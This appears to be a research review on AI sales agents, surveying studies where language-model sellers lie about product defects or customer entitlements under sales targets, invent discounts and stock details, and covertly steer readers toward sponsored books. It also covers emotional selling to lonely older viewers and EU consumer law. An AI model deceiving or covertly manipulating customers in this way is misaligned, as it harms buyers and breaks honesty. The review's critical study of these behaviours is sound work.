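Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied conversations instead of single pitches. Their AI seller knew a product's benefits and drawbacks. The simulated buyer had heard a vague rumour about one drawback and asked about it over three rounds. The researchers gave the seller 20 personalities, from one that would sell at all costs to one that valued long-term customer relationships.

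One AI judge compared the seller's statements with the product facts and scored honesty from 1 to 10. A second judge saw only the conversation and rated the product out of 10, and this rating served as the sales score. More honest sellers generally got lower sales scores.

The scoring makes such a trade-off likely. A product sounds better if the seller hides its defects, and the second judge cannot discover them. Nobody in the simulation decided whether to buy the product, so the sales score measures how attractive it sounded.

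Huan and colleagues then tried to make the sellers more honest by steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth, and recorded how these numbers differed. Adding a small amount of the main pattern in those differences as the model writes pushes its answers towards honesty without retraining. When the model was told to lie on factual questions, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

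In the sales test, steering made the sellers more honest and usually lowered their sales scores, but they still scored higher on sales than equally honest sellers that had only a personality prompt. Steering also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 61% to about 59% or 60%.

In one printed example of a suitability claim, a cyclist with sensitive skin asks about a helmet whose material causes severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. The unsteered seller first says that customers with sensitive skin have worn it without problems and "I'm confident you'll be one of them". It discloses the danger only when the buyer asks for evidence. The steered seller warns the buyer in its first reply, and it scores higher on both honesty (7 versus 4) and sales (4 versus 3).

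But the steered seller still makes unsupported claims. It names two plastics and recommends two other helmets, none of which appear in the product facts. Neither version mentions that the helmet's fastener fails more than 30% of the time. Steering a model away from lies may do little to stop it from making up details in passing or leaving out defects that the buyer doesn't ask about.

### Agents that know what a customer is owed

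A model may say something false because it doesn't know the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) tries to rule this out by testing the model's knowledge first. The study covers 18 models and eight kinds of customer service, including refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. Its 112 cases are based on real laws and company policies. In 64 of them the customer is entitled to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse.

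Before each conversation, the model read the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The same model then talked with a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. A conversation counted as containing a lie only if a judge, GPT-5.1, quoted a false statement by the model. The main results include only cases where the customer was owed something and the model had answered the question correctly.

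| Agent's instructions | Conversations with a lie |
|---|---|
| Resolve the request accurately | 2.1% or less for every model reported |
| Pursue a private business target, with no mention of lying | About 24% to 25% on average; 0% to 54% by model |
| Deny what the customer is owed and give a false reason | About 69% on average; 0% to 100% by model |

When given only a business target, GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied in less than 2% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Huan's study and one of the two in El and Zou's, lied in 47% to 50%. Results from Llama may greatly overstate the risk for a shop that uses a model that lies less often.

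The target was also harsher than an ordinary sales goal. In the refund cases, the agent had to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation", so it couldn't meet the target and also give the customer what they were owed. A skincare host can meet its target honestly by describing a cream accurately to people who might want it.

The researchers also trained Llama to reach the company's preferred outcome, and this didn't clearly increase lying. The lying rate was 51% before training and 50% or 52% afterwards, depending on the method. This fits poorly with El and Zou's conclusion, but the untrained model had reached that outcome in only 10% of conversations, so it had few examples to learn from. Training Llama to give customers what they were owed cut the lying rate to 40%.

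The study concerns what companies owe their customers, not whether products work. A written policy determines whether someone is due a refund, but the evidence on whether a serum fades dark spots comes from trials that the model may not have seen and that experts may interpret differently.

### Invented discounts

In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on SalesLLM, a set of 1,805 simulated sales conversations about consumer goods and financial services. Half of each model's score reflects how willing to buy the customer seems at the end, and half reflects how far the seller advanced the deal. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes offered discounts that weren't in their product information, despite instructions to stick to it, but don't say how often this happened.

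In one conversation about running shoes, DeepSeek-Chat scored 8.5 out of 10 and GPT-4o scored 4.2, largely because DeepSeek kept moving the conversation towards a purchase. DeepSeek also invented a detail, telling the customer, "We have your size in stock", although the customer hadn't mentioned a size. Su and colleagues call such details "beneficial hallucinations", though the benefit goes to the seller. An equally confident guess about whether a supplement is safe to take with blood pressure tablets could harm a customer.

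About 12% of the consumer products used to build SalesLLM's scenarios were health or beauty items. The judge is instructed to mark sellers down for over-promising, but the benchmark has no separate score for truthfulness. A company that used it to choose a sales model could therefore unknowingly pick one that invents discounts.

### What simulated customers leave out

Su and colleagues also tested how much the choice of simulated customer matters by comparing GPT-4o with a model they had trained on more than 8,000 human sales conversations. The sellers' scores with the two customers correlated only moderately in Chinese (0.57) and weakly in English (0.24). GPT-4o was easier to persuade. It also acted like a salesperson instead of a customer in about 17% of its turns, compared with about 9% for the trained model.

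Pressure can also backfire. In one follow-up conversation, an agent pushed a fitness tracker with a limited-time discount, stories of happy customers and a warning about low stock. The trained customer, who had earlier promised to think about it, asked the agent to stop sending messages. According to the researchers, GPT-4o responds politely to such pressure, so a test that used it as the customer could make pushy selling look harmless.

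Simulated customers never use the product, so none of them gets a rash from a cream, returns a useless capsule or warns a friend. A shop that loses money on returns and complaints has some reason to prefer an honest seller, but these simulations leave that reason out. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) sets out a way to test sales agents on live shoppers, including whether any gain in revenue comes with more returns, cancellations, unsupported claims or complaints. Honesty may also hurt sales less than the simulations imply, since in one field trial, training an agent to respect constraints reduced its selling performance only slightly.

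### Extending the result to health claims

It is unclear whether pressure to sell would distort health claims more than claims about electronics. Buyers often can't tell whether a capsule works, so a supplement seller who exaggerates is less likely to lose repeat business. But developers train many models to be careful about medical advice, and that caution might remain after sales training.

To find out, researchers could repeat El and Zou's experiment with skincare and supplements. They could give the judge the evidence behind each product as well as its description, because the description may contain false claims. Experts should check a large sample of the judge's decisions and count efficacy claims, suitability claims and invented testimonials separately. Researchers could also use the August study's knowledge check. For example, they could ask the model whether a trial shows that a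 serum fades dark spots before giving it anything to sell, and then see whether its answer changes when it has a sales target.

Counting false statements would miss some deceptive sales talk. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a simulated support agent that avoided a laptop buyer's questions with vague promotional language. The agent scored zero on two measures of deception because it never said anything clearly false, but it scored 0.6, a high score, on a third measure that compared the buyer's beliefs with the facts. To test a sales pitch for a face cream, researchers could have real people read it, ask them what they think the cream will do for their skin, and compare their answers with the evidence.

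## Experiments and field trials with real shoppers

Several research teams have tested AI sellers on real people, some in controlled experiments and others on working shopping sites. Language models can clearly change what people choose and raise a shop's sales. How often they do this with false claims is much less clear, and none of these teams followed buyers of a health product to find out whether it worked.

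### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed titles and treated them as sponsored, which most readers didn't know. The sponsored books therefore suited readers no better than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

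One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles at the top. Each reader in the other four groups chatted with one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The chat instructions differed by group.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
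| Chat, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

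Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. Telling the model to persuade readers more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, and the five models didn't differ significantly. When the model had to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but hardly anyone could tell which books it was promoting.

The models seldom promoted sponsored books with outright falsehoods. Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' sales tactics into 11 types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. Without the labels or the instruction to hide, plausible praise that the catalogue didn't support, such as a claim about a book's critical reception, was 43 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue contradicted were only 3 points more common. A check for provable falsehoods alone would therefore have missed most of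 the unsupported claims.

Playing down the other books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored ones. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind. A skincare agent could easily do the same without saying anything false, by describing the shop's own serum at length and giving a cheaper one half a sentence.

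After choosing a book, readers could swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, since most readers in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Among readers who had chatted with the openly persuasive model, the share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Readers who had used the search page barely changed their minds.

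Choosing a novel is also a matter of taste, with little at stake. Someone choosing a supplement to take with blood pressure tablets might be more careful, or might rely on the agent more because they can't judge the answer themselves. The experiment can't show which.

### What the "Sponsored" label changed

Readers in the labelled group were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than readers who got the same sales talk without either notice. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that labels have no effect.

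After correction for the study's ten comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label could be useful, useless or even slightly harmful. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of about 400 people to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. If the label's true effect were 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about one time in seven under their correction. Even without the correction, they would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

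The comparison also warrants caution because the researchers ran the unlabelled chats in January and the labelled ones in February, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other over the same period. They also introduced the warning and the labels together, so the effect of either one alone is unknown.

The data show that most of the sales talk's effect remained when readers saw the notices. These readers still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than readers who got neutral descriptions (interval 19.5 to 37.8), compared with 34.4 points more often for unlabelled sales talk. Even if the notices cut sponsored choices by 15.2 points, more than half of the 34.4-point effect would remain.

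The label didn't make the models' sales talk any milder, and the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which may be part of the problem. Unlike a printed advertisement, a chat agent can give shoppers reasons to disregard its "Ad" label.

### Persuasion towards true and false answers

Quiz questions have right answers, unlike a choice of novel, so they can show whether a model is as persuasive when it argues for a false answer as for a true one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

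| Who tried to persuade | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude's true arguments raised that score by 12 points and its false ones lowered it by 15. Both effects were larger than those of the paid humans. The comparison between true and false arguments slightly favours the false ones, because a score of 70% has more room to fall than to rise.

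People were still less likely to accept false answers. They gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. But much of this difference probably came from what people already knew. A shopper who asks whether a particular plant extract helps with sleep may not know enough to judge the answer, so a false one could be as convincing as a true one.

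The quiz takers also became more resistant to Claude's false arguments, following them about 1.6 points less often with each question. There was no significant drop in how often they followed its true arguments. Those who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude afterwards. Some of them may have known more, but people who resisted a human persuader in the same way didn't become warier of that person.

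A supplement buyer rarely gets such a moment. The agent may make only one or two claims about the capsule, and the buyer can't tell from the chat which is wrong.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered scores from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers to a partly different set of questions. Both models are about two years old, and newer ones may be more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues also linked part of Claude's advantage to words of complete certainty such as "absolutely" and "definitely". This is a concern for health products because "definitely safe" needs far more evidence than "no problems known".

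### Telling people that the seller is a machine

A label that identifies the speaker as AI gives different information from a "Sponsored" label, which reveals a commercial motive. An older field experiment suggests that AI disclosure can have a very large effect. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to sales calls from either a voice bot or a human worker. These people were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

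When customers didn't know they were talking to a bot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The figure is mainly of historical interest because the bots followed a tight script, the calls were unsolicited, and few customers in 2019 had much experience of talking with AI. Luo and colleagues found that earlier experience of AI reduced the effect, and many more shoppers have that experience now. Revealing the bot later in the call also reduced the loss of sales, but a European seller can't do this because EU law now requires disclosure by the first interaction.

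*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a more recent field experiment on advertising, with over 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched three seconds of video, especially when the influencer looked highly realistic. These measures don't show whether disclosure reduced purchases, but the result suggests that a label would reduce engagement more for a convincing artificial dermatologist than for a cartoon.

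The content of the notice may matter too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for a position on a contested issue. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" card and a banner based on the EU's label design. Others were told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and this disclosure reduced persuasion. The result may not apply to purchases, so researchers should repeat the test in a shop. A notice such as "This assistant's job is to sell you our products" would be cheap to try, and it gives shoppers a reason for caution that "AI-generated" doesn't.

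### A chatbot where there was no service

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase had the biggest effect. In September and October 2023, the platform randomly assigned 44,614 people who had asked such questions to either the chatbot or its usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

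Sales per person were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, with a wide margin of error (about 5% to 28%). The share of people who bought something rose from about 6% to 7.4%, but buyers spent no more than before. Some of the gain may reflect the irritation of people who got no answer. In further tests, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff, and a chatbot that could pass difficult cases to a person increased sales by 25% over no service.

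Higher sales don't imply deception, because a shopper may have a good reason to buy a lamp after learning that it fits a European socket. The platform withheld the transcripts to protect confidentiality and privacy, so Fang and colleagues could see who had talked to the chatbot and what they bought, but not what it had told them. They say their data can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive wording.

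Instead, they looked for signs of regret. Return rates didn't change significantly over the following year, and the share of positive ratings rose by 4.5%, though this was only weakly significant. Only about 3,000 people in the chatbot test bought anything, so a modest rise in returns could have gone undetected. Across the platform's AI tools, newer and less active shoppers responded most. This may be because they had the most to gain from clear answers, but these shoppers are probably also the least able to recognise when an answer is wrong.

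One of the researchers worked for the platform during the project and two others were consultants to it.

### The Javo trial

*Selling in the Wild* reports the largest trial of a dedicated AI seller. The trial tested Javo, a chat sales agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B and trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The paper's only author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, founded and runs the company that operates Javo. He does not claim that the study had independent statistical review, registration or external ethics approval, and he recruited many of the sites through a network of clients and agencies.

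From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2 or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, it also assigned some visitors to human chat staff. Twelve sites sold beauty and personal care products and six sold speciality food and drink. The rest included furniture shops, hotels and language schools. There was no category for supplements or medicines.

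Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). It was 16.9% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which had the same chat window, product tools and disclosure. Together, these figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned the sites about 6% less than having no agent, which is surprising because the platform's 2023 chatbot increased sales. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be zero, but the result is still a good reason for an outside team to repeat the trial.

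On the sites with human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Javo disclosed in its greeting that it was an AI. The result looks very different from the sharp drop in sales that Luo and colleagues found in 2019, but the trial had no group in which the AI hid its identity, so it can't measure the effect of disclosure. People who dislike bots could also avoid the chat, so those who used it may have differed from those who chatted with a person.

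The companies had an obvious reason to prefer the AI, which cost $0.06 per conversation against $3.40 for a human.

### What Javo could say about health

The beauty and food sites allowed Javo to make only the health claims written in their own product data. It also didn't ask about or infer a visitor's health. Its training included 34,000 examples of respecting limits, such as not making claims absent from the catalogue and not offering unauthorised discounts.

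Auditors who didn't know which seller they were reading checked 2,000 conversations from each AI agent. They found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of the general model's. Both agents used the same catalogue and output filter, so Javo's training probably explains much of the difference. But Javo's rate is based on only about a dozen turns with unsupported claims, out of some 8,000 (about four agent turns per conversation).

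The rate is almost a hundred times lower than the 14% in Chen's test of the skincare host Ottilie, but Chen used a stricter marking rule. The Javo auditors looked for statements about products, prices, availability, delivery or policy that the site's data didn't support.

In the audit, "supported" meant that a claim matched the site's data, whether or not the data were true. If a product page falsely promises that a serum erases wrinkles in a week, an agent can repeat the promise without adding to the 0.15% counted as unsupported. The restriction on health claims has the same weakness. It prevents the agent from making up a claim that a product cures eczema, but it allows the agent to repeat any misleading health claim already on the product page.

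Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo without the training on limits. It scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, compared with 7.01 for the full version, a difference small enough to be chance. The training therefore reduced selling skill little, if at all. On a separate test of handling retail tasks within a store's rules, the version without the training succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version. Both tests used simulated customers, and the version without the training was never tried with live shoppers. Its rate of unsupported claims is also unknown, so the 15-point gap is only indirect evidence about honesty.

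### How many unsupported claims the rate implies

Even a 0.15% rate amounts to about 2,700 unsupported claims over five months. Javo held 452,000 conversations in that time, and the median conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the agent. That makes roughly 1.8 million agent turns, 0.15% of which is about 2,700.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The average conversation was about as long as the median one. A few very long chats would raise the total.
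- The agent wrote half of the messages.
- The audited turns were typical of the rest, and the auditors caught every unsupported claim.
- Each turn that failed contained one such claim.

The rate is probably based on about a dozen cases, so chance alone makes it very uncertain. Allowing for that gives a range of roughly 1,400 to 4,700. The same calculation for the GPT-5.2 agent, which had 459,500 conversations of about three agent turns each, gives around 7,700.

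Most of these claims were probably not about a product's effects on the body. The auditors' example of a violation is a claim that a sofa ships in three days when, according to the data, it takes four to six weeks. If the 12 beauty sites had 12% of Javo's conversations and an average error rate, shoppers there received about 325 unsupported claims, some of which would have concerned price or delivery. The total is a poor guide to harm because one wrong answer about an allergen could put someone in hospital, while a late sofa is a nuisance.

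### Why returns and complaints miss useless products

In the Javo trial, buyers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent. Complaints came to 0.18 per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 without. These figures are reassuring for furniture or clothing, because a buyer who was told that a blue sofa is green will find out when it arrives.

Joint supplements are different because joint pain comes and goes, and people tend to buy them when their knees are at their worst. They are likely to feel better soon afterwards whether or not the capsules work. Those who feel better credit the capsules, leave five stars and order another bottle. Buyers who feel no better may not tell the shop, either because they think the product needs more time or because returning an opened bottle isn't worth the trouble.

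Exaggerated claims can even raise a product's ratings. A buyer who expects to sleep well may feel better rested after taking an inactive capsule and so give it a higher rating. For this reason, the higher ratings in Fang's trial, though good evidence about phone cases, are much weaker evidence about sleep aids.

Buyers also can't complain about a false claim unless they know it is false. A shopper who heard that a trial had proved a serum's effect would have to look for the trial and fail to find it. Returns and complaints are more useful for detecting some suitability errors, such as a cream for sensitive skin that causes a rash within a day, but they are bad for detecting delayed harm. If a capsule weakens the effect of a prescribed medicine, the buyer and the doctor may both miss the connection. If someone puts off seeing a doctor because an agent recommended a supplement, the shop has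 no record of the delay.

The trial's safety limit for complaints was also too loose to detect harm on this scale. It allowed an increase of up to 0.05 complaints per 1,000 visitors, or 280 extra complaints among Javo's 5.6 million visitors. If one in ten of the estimated 2,700 unsupported claims had led to a complaint, Javo could still have stayed within the limit. A good agent may also prevent ordinary complaints by answering questions about delivery, which would hide an increase in complaints about false claims.

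*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a more informative field experiment. Researchers would randomly assign visitors to an agent that puts the buyer first, the same agent with instructions to sell, or a model trained for sales, all with the same product tools. They would measure revenue, returns and complaints, and count unsupported claims and sales of products that didn't suit the buyer. People who didn't know which agent had given the advice would judge its accuracy. The paper reports no results from such an experiment.

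For supplements and skincare, the researchers would also need to contact buyers weeks later and ask what they believed the product would do, what else they were taking and whether they had put off seeing a doctor. Since it would be unethical to assign anyone to hear false health claims, the researchers could instead randomly give some shoppers a stricter version of a shop's existing agent and see whether fewer of them form false beliefs.

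## Studies of emotional persuasion and vulnerable viewers

Some AI sales talk persuades viewers more by making them fond of the seller than by making claims about the product. An AI presenter that calls viewers "auntie", expresses concern for them and then recommends a tea may never say anything false. In the most relevant study, lonelier older people said they were slightly more willing to buy. But the evidence on emotional selling comes from questionnaires and interviews, mostly about everyday goods. The law only partly protects lonely buyers.

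### Social presence and parasocial attachment

Social presence is the feeling that a figure on a screen is there with the viewer. Parasocial attachment is a lasting, one-sided sense of friendship with such a figure, like the affection some people feel for a newsreader they have never met. Presence can arise within a minute of video, while attachment presumably takes many evenings of viewing. An AI host that broadcasts around the clock is available every evening.

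Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, review early experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned their favours, although they knew they were dealing with machines. A viewer may therefore believe an "AI-generated" label and still feel that the character cares.

### Loneliness and a father who sells tea

Zou and Huang surveyed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 or older in early 2026. Participants first rated their loneliness on three statements, such as "I feel I lack companionship". They then watched six one-minute videos from two accounts on WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. The videos follow Jianguo, an AI-generated father, and his son Xiaohai. The pair address viewers as if they were relatives, talk about being lonely and ask for company. At the end of each family story, Jianguo recommends nail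 clippers or tea, with a link to buy. All the videos carried an AI label.

Afterwards, participants rated the characters and their own reactions to them. Besides social presence, the researchers measured empathy, meaning how much viewers understood and shared the characters' feelings. They didn't measure parasocial attachment, which a single viewing was very unlikely to create.

The table shows how strongly each of four ratings was associated with each reaction when the other three ratings were held equal. A figure of 0.25 means that viewers who were one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) lonelier scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on social presence.

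| Viewer's rating | Link to social presence | Link to empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Own loneliness | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Emotional appeal of the videos | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Similarity between viewer and character | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| How human the character seems | 0.19 | 0.08 (not significant) |

Social presence and empathy in turn predicted purchase intention, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.41. Through these two reactions, viewers who were one standard deviation lonelier scored slightly higher on purchase intention, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The simple correlation between loneliness and purchase intention was much stronger, at 0.59, but lonelier viewers also found the videos more moving and the characters more like themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of that correlation was due to loneliness.

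Zou and Huang also looked for combinations of ratings associated with high purchase intention. The most stable combination was strong emotional appeal and strong empathy, whether or not the viewer was lonely. Loneliness was central only when viewers also felt similar to the character, and it became less important when the researchers changed the settings of the analysis. A moving story may therefore sell tea to many people who aren't lonely.

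### What "purchase intention" measures

Viewers spent no money in the study. The purchase intention score averages their agreement with four statements, including that they intend to buy what the character recommends in future and that they are willing to recommend the products to others.

The average score was 4.0 out of 5, which can't be a literal forecast of sales. In the chatbot trial that Fang and colleagues ran on a shopping platform, only 7.4% of people who asked about a product and got the chatbot bought something. Loneliness also averaged 3.9 out of 5, and every other rating fell between 3.7 and 4.0. It is more likely that many participants tended to agree with whatever statement they read than that they were unusually lonely and unusually interested in buying nail clippers. All the statements point in the same direction, so this habit would strengthen every link in the table. Zou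 and Huang ran a standard test for such bias and found no severe problem, but the test is weak.

Zou and Huang chose cheap, low-risk products so that the answers would reflect feelings about the characters and not worries about the goods. This suits their question but limits what the study can show about harm. Someone who buys nail clippers out of sympathy for Jianguo loses very little, whereas taking a supplement in place of a prescribed medicine could do serious damage. However, viewers might think harder before buying a supplement, and Zou and Huang caution that health products may produce different reactions.

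### Viewers who trust a human host more

In another experiment, younger viewers responded less favourably to an AI host. Lin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Conditional trust pathways in live-streaming commerce*, randomly assigned 439 Chinese adults to watch a recorded clip of either Luo Yonghao, a well-known internet celebrity, or an AI avatar modelled on him selling soft drinks.

| Average rating out of 7 | Human host | AI host |
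|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the host | 5.40 | 3.35 |
| Responsiveness of the host | 2.74 | 5.12 |
| Trust | 4.88 | 4.11 |
| Purchase intention | 4.71 | 4.17 |

The AI host's apparent responsiveness increased trust mainly among viewers who said they used livestreams to shop efficiently. Even so, the estimates in Lin and colleagues' model imply that very efficiency-minded viewers with an average interest in entertainment trusted the human host more, by about 0.3 points. For equally efficiency-minded viewers with little interest in entertainment, the gap was about 0.1 points.

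The comparison has several flaws. The clips came from real broadcasts and differed in length, price and bundle size as well as host. Participants couldn't ask either host questions, so they could only guess at "responsiveness" from appearances. The researchers also excluded participants who weren't sure whether the host was human, and these may have been the people the avatar persuaded most.

Sales can be high even when experiments find low trust. Lin and colleagues report that Luo's AI double sold goods worth more than 55 million yuan (nearly $8 million) in its first broadcast, which drew over 13 million viewers. Luo's fame probably explains much of that.

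### Disappointment, guarantees and scripted hosts

Qin, Li and Mi (2026), in *Understanding Chinese Consumers’ Purchase Resistance in Virtual Live Streaming Rooms*, surveyed 375 people who had watched virtual hosts on Taobao. Viewers who found the host less humanlike than they had expected were more dissatisfied, and dissatisfied viewers were far more inclined to refuse to buy.

Dissatisfaction was also associated with consumers' doubts about whether a product would suit them, but not significantly with doubts about its quality. An AI host selling skincare could remove doubts about suitability by making up a claim such as "it's perfect for sensitive skin".

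In a follow-up experiment, 252 people watched a virtual host sell mobile phones. Half of them also saw guarantees on the screen, including free returns and a fourfold refund for fakes. The guarantees reduced resistance from 4.0 to about 3.5 out of 7, which was only just statistically significant. A refund promise is less useful to someone buying a sleep capsule than to someone buying a phone, because the capsule buyer may never find out that the product doesn't work.

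People can also trust AI hosts because of an outdated idea of how they work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of differences between AI streamers and human streamers*, interviewed 28 people at a Chinese university in late 2024. In follow-up questions, about 93% said they generally trusted AI hosts, mainly because a host that follows a script is less likely to exaggerate than a human. That reasoning made sense for hosts that only read prepared text, but it doesn't fit a host like Ottilie, which composes its replies during the broadcast and made unsupported claims in 14% of them in Chen's test.

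The interviewees added that trust had little influence on what they bought. They cared more about the product, the atmosphere and the interaction. AI hosts suited them when they already knew what they wanted, and human hosts when they were watching for fun. Li and colleagues conclude that sellers should use human hosts for cosmetics, but didn't test how this would affect sales.

### When each result appears

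These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Zou and Huang compared older viewers of the same AI characters with one another, Lin and colleagues compared an AI host with a human one, and Qin and colleagues compared AI hosts with what viewers had expected. A lonely woman of 70 could warm to Jianguo more than her neighbour does, yet trust a human host more than an AI one and switch off a clumsy avatar within seconds.

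Viewers seem to respond most to a warm manner when they want company or entertainment, and to quick, clear answers when they plan to buy something. Emotional persuasion isn't confined to older people. *Understanding Consumer Purchase Intention in Virtual Live Streaming* (Ji, 2026), a survey of 197 viewers of virtual hosts on Taobao, found that friendliness and empathy made a host seem more capable of feeling, which was associated with higher purchase intention.

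The effect of age itself remains untested, because Zou and Huang had no participants under 65 and Lin and colleagues had none over 50. There is also little reason to think that AI created the link with loneliness. Zou and Huang cite research from 2011 in which lonelier older viewers of television shopping formed stronger one-sided bonds with human presenters.

### Why these studies can't show unwise purchases

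None of these five studies recorded a real purchase or followed anyone's health. The field trials with shoppers recorded purchases, but they didn't measure loneliness or separate emotional appeals from useful answers.

To show that AI emotion causes unwise purchases, researchers would have to establish that it changed what people bought and that the purchases were bad ones. A survey taken at one sitting can't easily establish the first, because viewers who already wanted some tea may have rated Jianguo more warmly as a result. Lonely people may also have more free time, less money or worse health, any of which could affect how they shop. Researchers who fit a statistical model to such data have to assume which way the influence runs, and a good fit doesn't prove the assumption.

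Random assignment, as in the soft drinks experiment, deals with much of this problem. But a short clip followed by a questionnaire still leaves out the price, how much money the viewer has, the time to reconsider before buying, and the effect of watching the same host night after night.

The second part needs a standard for "unwise", because tea bought from a likeable character may be a good purchase. Researchers could call a purchase unwise if buyers regretted it once they knew how the seller had influenced them, if they held false beliefs about the product, or if they went without something they needed in order to pay for it, but a purchase intention score measures none of these.

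A better experiment would give older volunteers real money to spend and show them the same honest product information, with or without the family-style talk. Researchers could then reveal the tactic and offer refunds, much as Salvi and colleagues did with e-books. To study attachment, they would need to run the experiment for weeks. Using a harmless product such as tea would keep it ethical but would leave the question about medicines unanswered.

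### The vulnerable consumer in EU law

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts normally ask how a practice affects an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, makes the common objection that people, especially vulnerable people, often don't behave this way online.

The directive adjusts the standard in two situations. If a seller aims an ad at a particular group, such as older women with joint pain, the court considers an average member of that group. It does the same for an ad that isn't aimed at anyone in particular, if all of these conditions hold:

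- A clearly identifiable group is particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product.
- The reason is mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.
- The practice is likely to distort the buying decisions of that group only.
- The seller could reasonably have foreseen this.

This test changes whose reaction counts when a court decides whether a practice is unfair, but it doesn't forbid selling to vulnerable people. For Jianguo's videos, a court could consider the reaction of an average viewer over 65, but it would still need to find the sales talk misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair.

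Loneliness isn't on the list of reasons for vulnerability. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interprets the list broadly to include vulnerability that depends on a person's situation, but courts don't have to follow that guidance. A private chat fits the test even less well, because a single shopper who mentions her husband's death isn't obviously a "clearly identifiable group".

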